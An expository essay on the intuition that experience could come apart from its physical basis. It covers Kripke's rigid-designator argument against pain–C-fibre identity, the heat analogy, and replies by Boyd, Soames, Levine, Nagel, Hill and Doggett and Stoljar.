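# The intuition that experience could differ from its physical basis, and what it is evidence for

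## What the intuition is and why identity theories must explain it

The stock example of an experience and its physical basis is pain and the firing of C-fibres, thin nerve fibres that carry signals of injury. In the 1950s and 1960s, U. T. Place, J. J. C. Smart, David Lewis and David Armstrong argued that pain is some such process in the nervous system, in the way that lightning is an electrical discharge, and does not merely accompany it. Scott Soames (2015) recounts in *Kripke on Mind-Body Identity* that early versions of the theory left it to neuroscientists to find out which process. "C-fibre firing" has served as a placeholder ever since. Saul Kripke, whose *Naming and Necessity* (1980) is the source of the best-known objection to the theory, admits there that he knows virtually nothing about C-fibres.

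Suppose that Jones has a toothache at six o'clock while his C-fibres fire. It seems to many people that the same firing could have occurred in the same brain while Jones felt nothing, or felt something else. This is the intuition of contingency. A given physical state and a given experience seem only contingently connected, so that one could occur without the other. In *Does Nagel's Footnote Eleven Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, Tyler Doggett and Stoljar compare this intuition with a thesis that many philosophers accept, that no two worlds alike in physical facts can differ in mental facts. The thesis, which is inconsistent with the intuition, is a way of stating physicalism, the view that the physical facts necessitate all the facts, including those about experience.

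### Four forms of the intuition

In one form of the intuition, the physical state could occur with no experience at all. The extreme case is the philosophical zombie, which is physically identical to a conscious being but has no experience. Few people, if any, believe that zombies exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on them, many hold that they are at least conceivable and some that they are possible, and the claim that they are possible serves as a premise against physicalism.

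In another form, inversion, the physical state occurs with a different experience. Kripke imagines that God, in creating the world, has made creatures whose C-fibres can fire. It seems that He still has to make them feel the firing as pain, and not "as a tickle, or as warmth, or as nothing". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* describes two people who behave in exactly the same way towards a colour but have opposing experiences of it. This case is milder because their brains might differ. Inversion is a problem for an identity theory when the two people's brains are the same.

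The remaining forms start from the experience. It seems that the same pain could have occurred in a different body, such as that of a creature with different nerves and no C-fibres, or without any body. Descartes used this last form, the old one, when he argued that his mind was distinct from his body because the mind could exist without the body. Kripke remarks that Descartes could equally well have started from the body existing without the mind.

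The forms of the intuition do not all threaten the same views. If pain in a body without C-fibres is possible, then pain is not C-fibre firing, but physicalism can still be true, since the other creature's physical make-up may necessitate its pain just as ours does. Zombies and inverted duplicates, if possible, refute both the identity and physicalism. Bodiless pain, if possible, refutes the identity and also the thesis about worlds, taken literally, because two worlds with nothing physical in them could then differ in whether anyone is in pain. A physicalist who claims only that the pains of actual creatures follow from their physical states can accept that bodiless pain is possible.

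### Three kinds of possibility

"Could have" has several senses, and the dispute depends on distinguishing them. Something is epistemically possible for someone if it may be the case for all they know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* gives the example of rain tomorrow, given what we know about the weather. Something is metaphysically possible if it could have been the case in the widest objective sense, whether or not the laws of nature allow it. In *Modal Science*, Timothy Williamson counts a proposition as metaphysically possible if and only if it is possible in at least one objective sense, meaning one that doesn't depend on what anyone knows or believes. A proposition is nomologically possible if it could have been true given the actual laws of nature, which Williamson, in the same paper, defines as being metaphysically possible together with those laws.

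Gold illustrates the difference between epistemic, metaphysical and nomological possibility. Before chemists knew gold's structure, it was epistemically possible that its atomic number was 78. Its atomic number is 79, and a substance with any other number would not be gold, even if it looked like gold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) explains that it was therefore never metaphysically possible for gold to have atomic number 78. The laws of nature forbid a lump of gold from travelling faster than light, so this is nomologically impossible, and it is also epistemically impossible for anyone who knows those laws. Many philosophers nevertheless think that the laws could have been different, and on their view it is metaphysically possible for the lump to travel faster than light.

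Philosophers disagree about whether the laws of nature could have been different. Necessitarians such as Sydney Shoemaker hold that the powers a property confers are essential to it, so the causal laws hold in every metaphysically possible world where the properties exist. Williamson does not rule out that metaphysical and nomological possibility coincide. If they do, a law of nature linking pain to C-fibre firing would be metaphysically necessary, and the intuition that the link is contingent would be false even if pain and the firing were distinct.

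On the more common view, the intuition is a claim about metaphysical possibility, so someone can have it without believing that zombies exist. Property dualists, who hold that the properties of experience are distinct from physical properties and not necessitated by them, can accept that a law of nature links the two without exception, but they hold that this law could have been different.

### Rigid designators and the necessity of identity

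Early identity theorists thought they could say that pain and C-fibre firing are in fact one thing but might have been distinct. They took such identities to be contingent, just as the first Postmaster General of the United States was the inventor of bifocals but might not have been.

Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* uses a distinction between terms to show what is wrong with the model. A possible world is a maximally specific way the world could have been. A rigid designator is a term that picks out the same thing in every possible world in which that thing exists. "Benjamin Franklin" is a rigid designator, but "the inventor of bifocals" is not, since in a world where a rival invented bifocals instead, the description picks out the rival. The description fails a simple test for rigidity because someone other than Franklin might have been the inventor of bifocals, while the name passes because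 nobody else might have been Franklin.

The second thing needed is a theorem of modal logic, which Ruth Barcan Marcus first derived in 1947. Read □ as "necessarily".

1. ∀x □(x = x)
2. ∀x ∀y [x = y → (□(x = x) → □(x = y))]
3. ∀x ∀y [x = y → □(x = y)]

The first line states that each thing is necessarily itself. Leibniz's law is that if x and y are the same thing, whatever is true of x is true of y. The second line applies this law to the property of being necessarily identical with x. The third follows from the other two. (The derivation sets aside the possibility that x did not exist.) Kripke argues that no pair of objects could be a counterexample, because two distinct objects are not identical and an object is necessarily identical with itself.

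The theorem is about things, but rigid designators let us apply it to sentences. If "a" and "b" are both rigid and "a = b" is true, then "a = b" is necessarily true. If one of the terms is a description like "the inventor of bifocals", the necessity does not follow. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), the contingent fact in the Postmaster case is that one person attained both distinctions. Franklin's identity with himself is not contingent.

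A truth that is necessary in this sense may still be a posteriori, meaning that we can know it only through experience. "Water is H2O" is an example. On Soames's idealised account, speakers introduce "water" for whatever property explains the salient features of nearly all the samples they have come across, namely that they are clear and drinkable and that they boil and freeze at certain temperatures. Chemistry showed that this is the property of being H2O. Because both terms are rigid, the identity holds in every possible world that contains water, and a clear, drinkable liquid with another composition would not be water.

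Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, helps to distinguish the two notions. The conjecture is either necessarily true or necessarily false. Nobody knows which, so for all anyone knows it could be either, although one of the two is impossible. Soames makes a similar point about cases like water, where the evidence that establishes an a posteriori necessity rules out impossibilities that we could not have recognised as impossible by thought alone.

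### Why the seeming has to be an illusion

Kripke takes "pain" and "C-fibre firing" both to be rigid, meaning that each picks out the same phenomenon in every possible world where that phenomenon exists. He thinks it would be absurd to suppose that pain could have been a different phenomenon. If pain is C-fibre firing, then, it is C-fibre firing in every possible world where there is pain, and neither could occur without the other. Descartes argued that mind and body are distinct because they could exist separately, and Kripke calls it "plainly inadmissible" to accept that premise but deny the conclusion. The identity theorist must therefore deny that they could exist separately, and explain why it seems to so many people that they could.

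This does not settle whether identity theories are true. Kripke doubts that identity theorists can explain away the appearance of contingency as one can for heat and molecular motion, and he counts that heavily against the usual forms of materialism. Nagel (1998), in *Conceiving the Impossible and the Mind-Body Problem*, has no sympathy for the usual reductionist accounts of consciousness, but he still thinks that the "powerful appearance of contingency" must be an illusion.

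Some identity theorists propose that the brain event that is Jones's toothache is only contingently a toothache, as Franklin was only contingently an inventor. On their view, being a toothache consists in having certain typical causes and effects, so the event could have occurred without hurting even though it is identical to the toothache. Kripke replies that the very pain Jones feels could then have existed without being a pain, or a mental state of any sort, and he finds that self-evidently absurd. Soames is less sure. He points out that the rigidity of "pain" does not show that each pain is essentially a pain, since "hot" is rigid too and a hot stove could have been cold.

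It is also unclear what rigidity means for a general term. "Cat" applies to different animals in different worlds, and in some worlds to none, so it cannot be rigid in the sense of always applying to the same animals. The University of Notre Dame lecture notes *Kripke's Naming and Necessity* (2011) leave open whether any definition fits both Kripke's text and his conclusions. Soames proposes that a general term is rigid if it designates the same property or kind in every world where that property or kind exists, even if the instances differ. That seems adequate here, and the point can also be made without general terms. Soames names his current headache H and supposes that a neuroscientist names a certain stimulation of one of Soames's C-fibres C-Stim. If H is C-Stim, then necessarily H is C-Stim.

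### The same argument for functional and computational states

The same derivation applies if pain is a functional or computational state rather than a state of the nerves. A functional state is defined by its causal role, which in Soames's sketch of pain is to detect injury to the body and trigger the motives and actions that normally limit the damage and avoid a repeat. A computational state is defined by its place in a computation. In either case, call the state F. If "pain" is rigid, and "F" rigidly designates that state, then pain is F in every possible world or in none. A theorist who identifies pain with F can accept that a body without C-fibres could be in pain, provided that it has the right organisation. But she cannot accept that a system might have been in F and felt nothing, or felt a tickle. The intuition that this is possible is the intuition of contingency applied to F instead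 of nerve fibres, and she too must call it an illusion.

Her position differs from the similar view that "pain" means "whatever state plays the pain role", and that in humans this state happens to be C-fibre firing. On that view, "pain" works like the description "the inventor of bifocals". Soames observes that if evolution had gone a little differently, another sort of fibre, which he labels B, might have played the role, and human pain would then have been B-fibre firing. On this reading "pain" is not rigid, so Kripke's argument fails. C-fibres could have fired without pain, for instance in a brain with extra wiring that cancelled their usual effects.

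Even someone who gives up the rigidity of "pain" still has to explain why zombies seem possible. A zombie has the same wiring as we do. If C-fibre firing plays the pain role in Jones, it also plays that role in a duplicate of Jones under the same physical laws, so by this theory the duplicate is in pain.

Soames is drawn to the intuition himself. He imagines beings who register injury by something like hearing pleasant music, louder for worse wounds, and who react to it much as we react to pain. He does not know whether they feel pain, and he concludes only that Kripke's arguments are inconclusive. He is unsure whether an experience could vary while its role stayed fixed, a possibility that a theory identifying pain with its role rules out.

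Computational functionalism is the view that a system's computations fix its experiences. Its proponents need not claim that experiences are identical to computations. They must still explain the intuition that experience could differ from its physical basis if they mean that computations fix experiences in every metaphysically possible world. They don't have to explain it if they mean that computations fix experiences only under the actual laws of nature, and those laws could have been different. In that case they can agree that the same computation might have run without experience, and they can be property dualists.

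### Four things that go by the name of intuition

Writers on this subject use "intuition" and "conceivable" to mean at least four different things, and an argument can easily shift from one meaning to another.

The weakest is that the identity is not a priori, which means that reasoning without evidence could not show that pain is C-fibre firing. This is true whether or not anyone has a feeling about the matter, and it is true of many other identities. A woman may live next door to Samuel Clemens and read Mark Twain's stories without realising that her neighbour wrote them. She needs evidence to learn that Clemens and Twain are the same man, even though they could not have been two different men.

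Whether a person finds a contradiction in a case depends on how far they have looked. Someone might go through the description of a zombie and find no contradiction. Mathematicians have refuted neither Goldbach's conjecture nor its negation, yet one of the two is impossible. There may also be contradictions that only an ideal reasoner would find.

To imagine a case is to bring it to mind, perhaps by picturing Jones smiling while a scanner shows that his C-fibres are active. We may be wrong about what we have pictured. Kripke asks whether a particular wooden table could have been made of ice from the Thames. We can imagine an ice table in the same place that looks just like it, but he thinks we have then imagined a different table.

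The fourth is the inclination to believe that the case is possible. This is the intuition of contingency proper, and it is the only one of the four that an identity theorist has to call false. She can admit that the identity is not a priori, that she finds no contradiction in denying it, and that she can picture Jones smiling, because none of these by itself amounts to the claim that the firing could have occurred without the pain. Soames thinks the similar illusion about heat arises mainly because people mistake "we could not have known it without evidence" for "it could have been otherwise". He says an identity theorist can argue the same about pain, but he does not assert it himself. A person can also have the inclination without the belief. Nagel finds the appearance powerful but rejects what it suggests, much as someone may still see a stick in water as bent after feeling that it is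 straight.

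## Kripke's explanation of the heat case and why he denies it for pain

Kripke agrees with identity theorists that some identities only seem contingent. Heat is molecular motion, and because both terms are rigid designators, heat could not have been anything else. Yet it seems that scientists could have found heat to be something else, such as a fluid that flows from hot bodies to cold ones. Kripke explains how this illusion arises, then argues that the same explanation fails for pain. His case against the identity theory depends on that difference.

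### How heat seems to come apart from molecular motion

On Kripke's account, we pick out heat by a sensation, S, and "heat" is our name for whatever produces S in us. This settles what the word refers to without giving its meaning. A planet with burning fires and no animals would still be hot, although nothing there would produce S in anyone. So producing S is a contingent property of heat.

It follows that molecular motion might have failed to produce S, and that something else might have produced it. There could be creatures who get S from some other phenomenon and call that phenomenon "heat". Going by feeling, they would have the same evidence as we do. They would speak truly if they said "heat is not molecular motion", because their word "heat" would refer to that other phenomenon. Kripke thinks this possibility is the true part of the claim that heat might have turned out not to be molecular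 motion. We have noticed a real possibility and misdescribed it as heat without molecular motion.

The philosopher George Bealer distinguishes two versions of Kripke's explanation (Pereira 2023, *Bealer to Kripke, On Mental Properties*). One version uses people in the same epistemic situation as ours, such as the creatures just described. The other uses descriptions. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name the planet Venus, so Hesperus is necessarily Phosphorus. But we may associate the first name with "the body that appears in the west at sunset" and the second with "the body that appears in the east at sunrise". It is contingent that one body does both. Someone who confuses the statement about descriptions with the statement about names will think that Hesperus might not have been Phosphorus.

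Bealer prefers the version without descriptions because the other requires speakers to have a description in mind when they use a name. Kripke should not assume that they do, since he himself argued hard against descriptive theories of names. Bealer also requires any explanation of this kind to remove the force of the intuition that water might have been something else without weakening the intuition that water must be H2O.

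### Why the explanation fails for pain

To explain pain in the same way, an identity theorist needs a real possibility that we could mistake for C-fibre firing without pain. In the case of heat, that possibility was molecular motion that nobody feels as heat, so for pain it would be C-fibre firing that nobody feels as pain. But if Jones's C-fibres fire and he doesn't feel the firing as pain, he is not in pain. That would be C-fibre firing without pain, which the identity theorist has to say is impossible.

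The reverse case doesn't help the identity theorist either. Someone could have the sensation of heat when there is no heat, so the counterpart for pain would be someone who feels just as he would if he were in pain, but is not in pain. Kripke says there could be no such person, because to feel that way is to be in pain.

Kripke traces the difference to how we pick out heat and pain. We pick out heat by the sensation S that it produces in us, and it is contingent that heat produces S. No such sensation comes between a person and his pain. We pick out pain by how it feels, and Kripke takes that feeling to be essential to pain.

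He makes the point again with a story about God creating the world. To create heat, God only has to set molecules moving. A fire is hot before there is anyone to feel it, just as there was light before there were animals to see it. God's only remaining task is to make the motion felt as heat, which requires creatures with sensations, although it may seem that He must still turn the motion into heat. After creating C-fibre firing, God must still make the creatures feel it as pain. If He can leave that undone, He can create the firing without the pain, and the two are not identical.

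Written out in steps, the argument is as follows.

1. "Pain" and "C-fibre firing" are rigid designators.
2. So if pain is C-fibre firing, neither could occur without the other.
3. It seems that each could occur without the other.
4. So if pain is C-fibre firing, this seeming is an illusion, and the identity theorist owes an explanation of it.
5. In the case of heat, the explanation is that we pick heat out by a contingent property. Heat and that property really could come apart, and we mistake this for heat and molecular motion coming apart.
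6. We pick out pain by how it feels, which is essential to it. Whatever feels like pain is pain, and whatever does not feel like pain is not.
7. So pain cannot come apart from the property by which we pick it out, and there is no real possibility of that kind for us to mistake.
8. So the explanation that works for heat does not work for pain.
9. If something seems possible and nobody can explain the seeming away, we have a strong reason to think that it is possible.
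10. So unless someone finds another explanation, we have a strong reason to think that pain is not C-fibre firing.

Kripke never states step 9, and philosophers disagree about what it relies on. Wright (2018), in *Counter-Conceivability Again*, thinks the argument presupposes that conceivability is the best indicator of metaphysical possibility. He accepts this only when our concepts are adequate to the essential nature of the things we conceive of. When they aren't, he thinks we can conceive of something impossible quite lucidly. If step 6 is right, our concept of pain may meet this condition, but it is much less clear that most people's concept of C-fibre firing does.

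Byrne (2007), in *Possibility and Imagination*, denies that Kripke infers anything from what we can imagine. Kripke says that we cannot imagine a situation in which the Queen was born to Mr and Mrs Truman. Since this is easy enough to picture, Byrne takes him to mean only that no such situation is possible. On this reading, Kripke simply finds it intuitively correct that C-fibres could have fired without pain, and he needs only that most of us agree at first glance. Step 9 then says that an intuition stands until someone discredits it. (Some critics charge that this reasoning can be turned against the dualist.)

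Kripke says that explaining the intuition away is "not child's play" but may not be impossible. Near the end he grants that the failure of the usual analogies is "no proof that no moves are available", and that he cannot discuss every possibility. Soames reconstructs the argument in a stronger form, in which the impression of contingency isn't an illusion and the identity is therefore false. Steps 1 to 8 don't establish this, because they rule out one way of explaining the impression as an illusion and leave open whether there are others.

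### Boyd's reply: the illusion may concern the brain state

Kripke finds no confusion about pain that would explain the intuition, but the philosopher Richard Boyd replies in *Materialism without reductionism* (1980) that the confusion may be about C-fibre firing. Even if pain cannot differ from the way it appears, C-fibre firing can, because we detect it with tests and instruments. A person who seems to imagine pain without C-fibre firing may instead be imagining pain without the usual signs of C-fibre firing. Pain could occur without those signs even if it is identical to C-fibre firing.

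Ladstaetter (2014), in *On Boyd's Rebuttal of Kripke's Argument for Dualism*, compares Kripke's argument with Boyd's reply. Kripke changes the left-hand term of "water is H2O" to get "the phenomenon felt as water is H2O", which is contingent. The same change to "pain is C-fibre firing" gives "the phenomenon felt as pain is C-fibre firing". This is necessary if the original is true, so confusing the two statements can't explain why the original seems contingent. Boyd changes the right-hand term instead. It is contingent that water is the phenomenon that standard tests identify as H2O, and also that pain is the phenomenon that standard tests identify as C-fibre firing, because there could have been pain without any such tests. Ladstaetter concludes that Boyd is right, and that the apparent contingency can be explained for pain as it is for water.

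Boyd's explanation fits pain without C-fibre firing more naturally than C-fibre firing without pain. On his account, someone who thinks she is imagining a zombie must really be imagining a body that passes the tests for C-fibre firing although its C-fibres are not firing. This is an odd mistake to attribute to her, because she began by supposing that the zombie matches Jones molecule for molecule and never mentioned a test.

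In a chapter of Koons and Bealer's *The Waning of Materialism* (2010), Stephen White gives a more general answer on Kripke's behalf. According to White, once we make it clear that "water" names a natural kind, and that H2O is the kind that fills our lakes, we can no longer even think we are imagining water without H2O. Now suppose we make it equally clear that "pain" applies to whatever feels like pain, and that "C-fibre firing" names a kind of neural event, whatever any test may indicate. We can still easily imagine pain without C-fibre firing. If a confusion about tests were producing this intuition, clearing up the confusion should have removed it.

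A defender of Kripke can also deny that we need tests to say what we mean by a brain state. "H2O" describes what water is made of. Kripke invites anyone who doubts that "C-fibres" is rigid to replace it with a rigid term. A description of the arrangement of cells would do, and it would not pick out the brain state by how it appears to us.

White's answer seems to succeed against Boyd's explanation, but it is a weaker objection to the identity theory itself, since the intuition may have another cause that clearer definitions don't remove. White tries to rule this out with the principle that a true identity cannot be a posteriori if neither term picks out its object by a contingent property. The philosopher Brian Loar rejects the principle and holds that a concept of experience needs no contingent mode of presentation.

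### Whether Kripke is right about heat

Soames objects to step 5 of the argument. He denies that we notice a sensation and then define heat as its unknown cause. In his view, the sensation is our perception of heat, just as his visual experience of his dog Lilly is his perception of her. If he asks himself what "Lilly" refers to, he looks at the dog and answers "To her". If he asks what "heat" refers to, he moves close to the stove and answers "To that". He uses no description in either case, so he has none to confuse with the name.

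The same goes for what we conceive of. Lilly is essentially an animal, but Soames can conceive of her not being one. He says that he is then thinking of Lilly herself, without a property she could not have lacked, rather than misdescribing a robot that looks like her. He can do this because it takes evidence to know that she is an animal. He therefore attributes the illusion about heat to a confusion of epistemic with metaphysical possibility, and an identity theorist can give the same explanation for pain. Christopher Hill also rejects Kripke's account of heat.

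Soames draws a different contrast between heat and pain than Kripke does. Heat is something we perceive, while pain is itself a perception, normally of an injury, which is why there is no pain without an experience of pain. On this view, step 6 is roughly true but does not bear on whether pain is a brain state.

Kripke's defenders can give up the descriptions, as Bealer does, and claim only that people with the same evidence as ours could truly say "heat is not molecular motion", whether or not anyone has a description in mind. Bealer argues that the materialist cannot explain the pain case in the same way, because those people would have to use "pain" for a different feeling that they could not tell from pain, and there is no such feeling. Pereira thinks the materialist can still say that we have two concepts of one property and mistake them for concepts of two properties.

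The confusion Soames describes may be part of the cause, but it also doesn't explain by itself why pain is a harder case than heat. If we were only confusing epistemic with metaphysical possibility, pointing out the difference should help equally in both cases. It does seem to help with heat, but a reader who knows the difference from the previous section may still find it hard to believe that Jones's C-fibres could not have fired without pain.

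### Whether pain must feel like pain

Step 6 can also be resisted. In *The Inconclusiveness of Kripke's Argument Against the Identity Theory*, Double points out how much depends on the claim that pains are essentially painful. Fred Feldman rejects that claim and prefers to say that a pain's physical nature is essential to it. If he is right, the event that is Jones's toothache could have occurred without hurting, and we can accept half of the intuition without giving up the identity. Double finds both views plausible and sees no good reason, at the present stage of the debate, to accept one over the other.

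Kripke holds that a brain state has its physical nature essentially, and so that Jones's brain state could not have existed without that particular arrangement of cells. An identity theorist who also accepts that pains are essentially painful must therefore say that this toothache could not have existed without a specific arrangement of molecules. Feldman can accept this, but he must deny that the toothache has to hurt. Anyone who shares Kripke's sense that this denial is absurd will reject Feldman's view.

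Soames reconstructs a second argument from Kripke's text in which the same claim does most of the work. It does not mention illusions at all. Suppose that each pain is essentially a pain and each C-fibre firing is essentially a C-fibre firing. If the pains are the firings, then

∀x □(x is a pain ↔ x is a C-fibre firing).

Soames then imagines a possible world in which surgeons have given him extra "D-fibres", which counteract the effects of his C-fibres. The same firing that gave him a headache this morning in the actual world also occurs in the imagined one, but there he feels pleasure, so the firing is not a pain there. If whatever is a pain is essentially a pain, then the firing isn't a pain in the actual world either. Soames accepts the reasoning but doubts the premise that pains are essentially pains, since an event that counts as a pain because of its causal role might not have played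 that role.

Even if the premise is true, this argument proves less than Kripke needs. The brain with D-fibres is physically different from the actual one, so an identity theorist can reply that pain is a larger state, such as C-fibre firing with nothing to counteract it. The example does not show that this larger state could occur without pain. To show that, we would need an example in which the whole brain is the same. We would then be relying on the intuition alone, and would still have to ask whether anyone can explain it away.

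Others doubt that a pain and its appearance must go together. In 1948 C. D. Hawkes and Nicholas Gotten reported on ten dying patients who had undergone lobotomies for intractable pain. The patients said they realised some pain was present when they thought about it, but were indifferent to it. If a pain can be present without bothering anyone, and perhaps without anyone noticing it until asked, then being in pain and feeling that one is in pain may be different things. A defender of Kripke can answer that the operation removed the distress and left the sensation. If that seems doubtful, she can restate the argument in terms of the feeling of hurting itself, rather than pain. The argument works equally well for that feeling, since it is hard to see how it could be present without feeling that way.

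Byrne separates pain from our awareness of it in a different way. When someone has a stabbing pain in the elbow, he seems to be aware of an unpleasant disturbance there. Byrne thinks the identity theorist should identify having stimulated C-fibres with seeming to be aware of this disturbance. The theorist never identified C-fibre firing with the disturbance itself. Smart likewise identified a brain process with having an after-image (a patch of colour one seems to see after a bright light), not with the after-image. C-fibres could therefore fire without any disturbance in the elbow, and the identity could still hold. To challenge it, one would need the intuition that they could fire without the person seeming to be aware of a disturbance, and Byrne doubts that people clearly have this intuition.

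That doubt seems too strong. When Kripke says that God could have let the creatures feel the firing as nothing, he is talking about what the creatures feel. A zombie is a being to whom nothing seems to hurt, and people who find zombies possible presumably understand this. Byrne may still be right that some of the intuition's appeal comes from confusing the two cases.

### Levine's explanatory gap

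None of these objections explains why the intuition is so much harder to give up for pain than for heat. In *Materialism and Qualia* (1983), Joseph Levine offers an explanation that does not require the identity to be false. He agrees with Kripke that "pain is the firing of C-fibres" seems contingent and that the usual account does not explain away this appearance. But he thinks a materialist can accept this and still hold that the identity is necessary, because what is epistemically possible may be metaphysically impossible. In his view, the intuition supports a claim about explanation.

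Knowing that heat is molecular motion lets physics and chemistry explain how heat makes the mercury in a thermometer expand and some gases rise. Before the discovery, we thought of heat as something with such effects, so once we understand how it has them, there is nothing left to explain about it. We can explain what pain does in a similar way. A sharp object excites nerve endings, which excite the C-fibres, which set off movements to avoid the injury. But this does not explain why pain feels the way it does, since nothing about the firing of C-fibres seems to fit that feeling better than another.

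Levine calls this an explanatory gap, and he thinks it produces the intuition. If nothing we know about C-fibre firing explains why it feels like pain, we can easily imagine that it feels like something else, or like nothing. Once we are clear about what we are imagining, we cannot imagine molecular motion without heat, because the motion explains everything there is to explain about heat. It does not explain why heat feels warm, but Levine considers this the same problem, since the feeling of warmth is an experience too. Kripke's account of heat succeeds by separating heat from the sensation S, which remains unexplained.

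The explanatory gap remains if pain is a functional state. Levine borrows Ned Block's example in which the entire nation of China is organised to satisfy the functional description of pain. It seems possible that the nation would not be in pain. We can ask why a state with that function should feel like pain, just as we can ask why the firing of C-fibres should.

Levine also argues that, because of the gap, we cannot tell which physical state pain is, even if it is one. He imagines aliens who behave as we do when hurt but have a hydraulic nervous system with "D-valves" in place of C-fibres. Pain might be C-fibre firing, or it might be the broader state of having either C-fibres firing or D-valves opening. Levine cannot see what evidence would decide between them. If we knew what it was about the firing that made it hurt, we could check whether the valves had the same feature, but we don't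 know.

Levine thinks it is reasonable to expect an explanation of the connection between a brain state and a feeling. He accepts the value of the gravitational constant as a brute fact because, as he understands it, no basic law explains it. But experience seems to occur only in highly organised physical systems, and he finds a brute fact at that level odd. He admits that he has no theory of what makes a phenomenon intelligible, so he can only make the demand for an explanation seem reasonable.

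If Levine is right, step 9 of Kripke's argument is much weaker in this case. A missing explanation would make the identity seem contingent whether or not it was true, so the fact that it seems contingent is weak evidence that it is false. Levine still thinks the gap is a problem for materialism, because he takes materialism to imply that physical mechanisms make every higher-level phenomenon intelligible. He sees no way for a materialist to avoid the problem except to deny or dissolve the intuition. He thinks this would mean going further towards denying that experiences have felt qualities than many materialists are prepared to go.

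## Two kinds of imagination as the source of the illusion

Levine traces the intuition of contingency to a missing explanation. Nine years earlier, in footnote 11 of "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), Thomas Nagel had traced it to the way we imagine things. Nagel thinks we imagine experiences in one way and brain states in another. Because the two ways are independent, an experience and a brain state would seem separable even if they were necessarily connected.

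### Nagel's footnote

According to Nagel, we imagine something perceptually by putting ourselves in a conscious state like the one we would be in if we perceived it, as when we picture a brain in a glass jar. We imagine something sympathetically by putting ourselves in a conscious state like the thing itself, as when someone remembers a toothache vividly enough to wince. We can imagine only mental states sympathetically, whether our own or someone else's.

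Suppose a woman tries to imagine Jones's toothache without any C-fibre firing. She brings on a faint version of a toothache and pictures what she would see if she looked into his head and found the C-fibres at rest. The ache doesn't interfere with the picture, so she seems to have imagined the toothache without the firing. Nagel argues that she would find this just as easy even if the two were necessarily connected. He says the same about imagining the firing without the toothache.

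Nagel's explanation avoids Kripke's objection to the identity theory because it doesn't need a real possibility that we mistake for C-fibre firing without pain. According to Pereira (2024), in *Nagel's Explanation of the Illusion of Contingency*, Kripke's explanation involves two situations, one possible and one impossible, whereas Nagel thinks we imagine a single situation in two ways. An identity theorist who accepts Nagel's explanation can agree with Kripke that whatever feels like pain is pain.

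### How Hill and McLaughlin developed it

Hill (1997), in *Imaginability, Conceivability, Possibility and the Mind-Body Problem*, defends the claim that every type of sensory state, such as pain, is identical with some type of physical state. He thinks Kripke's argument against this claim has "an answer that is fully satisfactory", and he builds his answer on Nagel's footnote. He first loosens Nagel's wording slightly to include indirect perception, because it is doubtful that anyone perceives C-fibre firing directly, as one sees a table.

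Hill observes that we seem able to combine any sympathetic imagining with any perceptual imagining. For example, a reader can picture the words on this page and, by drawing on her own state of mind, imagine that they are thinking about functionalism. Words cannot think, so being able to imagine something in this way seems a poor test of whether it is possible.

Hill also distinguishes two kinds of content. Content is commonsense if we can verify it by introspection or ordinary perception, for example that one's tooth aches. It is theoretical if we can verify it only by constructing theories and using laboratory apparatus, for example that certain C-fibres are firing. "Jones's C-fibres are firing but he feels no pain" mixes the two. So do "there is water without H2O", "there is heat without molecular motion" and "this is gold but its atomic number is not 79". The last three have seemed possible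 to people but are impossible, and Hill infers that the intuition about pain is probably mistaken as well.

Some people have the intuition without picturing anything, and Hill explains their case separately. In Pereira's summary, the grounds for applying the concept of pain differ from the grounds for applying the concept of C-fibre firing. We therefore cannot connect the two concepts by reasoning alone, and someone can, without contradicting herself, describe a case in which only one of them applies. If she has no scientific reason to think the case impossible, she takes it to be possible.

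In 1999 Hill and Brian McLaughlin defended this kind of explanation against David Chalmers, who uses zombies to argue against physicalism. Chalmers replied, "There will always be a cognitive explanation of a modal intuition!" If even correct intuitions have such explanations, finding one does not count against the intuition about zombies. Doggett and Stoljar agree that not just any psychological explanation would undermine the intuition, but they think some would. If a woman learned that zombies seemed possible to her only because of a drink she had just taken, she should stop relying on the intuition. Hill and McLaughlin therefore have to show that their explanation, which appeals to combining two kinds of imagination, also gives us a reason to stop relying on it.

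### Doggett and Stoljar's three readings

Doggett and Stoljar find three explanations in the footnote and in Hill's work, and reject all three. They concentrate on the case Nagel mentions only in passing, where the physical facts stay the same and the experience changes or disappears.

On one reading, we can picture the physical facts, and we can sympathetically imagine feeling different, but we can't do both in a single act of imagination, just as no single attitude is both a belief and a desire. Someone who thinks she has imagined the two together would therefore be mistaken.

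Doggett and Stoljar object that this explains away too much. If we could not combine the two kinds of imagination, we could not even imagine the actual world, which contains both brains and experiences. Nor could we imagine the perfect actor, who behaves exactly as if he were in pain but feels nothing, yet he seems easy to imagine. Hilary Putnam used this character against behaviourism, the view that to be in pain is just to behave, or be disposed to behave, in certain ways.

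The reading also explains too little, they argue, because we can imagine a zombie by picturing its body, without using sympathetic imagination at all. Similarly, we can imagine being blind by leaving out visual imagination, without picturing darkness. We don't have to imagine an experience first and then add "it's not like that", just as we don't have to give a liquid a colour before imagining it as colourless.

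Finally, they object that Nagel gives no good reason to think we can't combine perceptual and sympathetic imagination. We can easily imagine the look and feel of a lemon at the same time. Visual and tactile imagination may be parts of perceptual imagination, and perceptual and sympathetic imagination could likewise be parts of one larger faculty.

Doggett and Stoljar take Hill and McLaughlin to hold a weaker view, that we can combine the two kinds of imagination but the result is not a reliable guide to what is possible. On this view, we can imagine the perfect actor, but imagining him is no evidence that he is possible. Most critics of behaviourism think it is evidence. The view still does not apply to zombies if we can imagine them without sympathetic imagining.

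It is also unclear why combining the two kinds of imagining should be unreliable. If their independence were enough to make it so, combining imagined sight and hearing would be unreliable too. Being able to imagine hearing a smoke alarm through a closed door would then be no evidence that one could hear it. Hill's example of the thinking words shows that combining perceptual and sympathetic imagining can mislead us. Doggett and Stoljar reply that it sometimes leads to true conclusions, as they think it does with the actor.

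The last reading replaces the two faculties with Hill's two kinds of content. On this view, we go wrong when we imagine something partly commonsense and partly theoretical. But the perfect actor is a mixed case too. We can see that someone behaves much as we do, but we would need a camera or laboratory equipment to check that every small movement of his face was the same. Doggett and Stoljar say that the view therefore makes the actor impossible, but it implies only that imagining him is not evidence that he is possible. And a world of zombies does not seem to be a mixed case, since nobody could verify by introspection that everyone is a zombie. Anyone who introspects isn't one.

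Hill uses the examples of water, heat and gold to argue that mixed content misleads us, whatever the reason. Doggett and Stoljar accept that people made mistakes in these cases but deny that mixed content was the cause. They prefer Kripke's explanation.

### Whether we know what we are imagining

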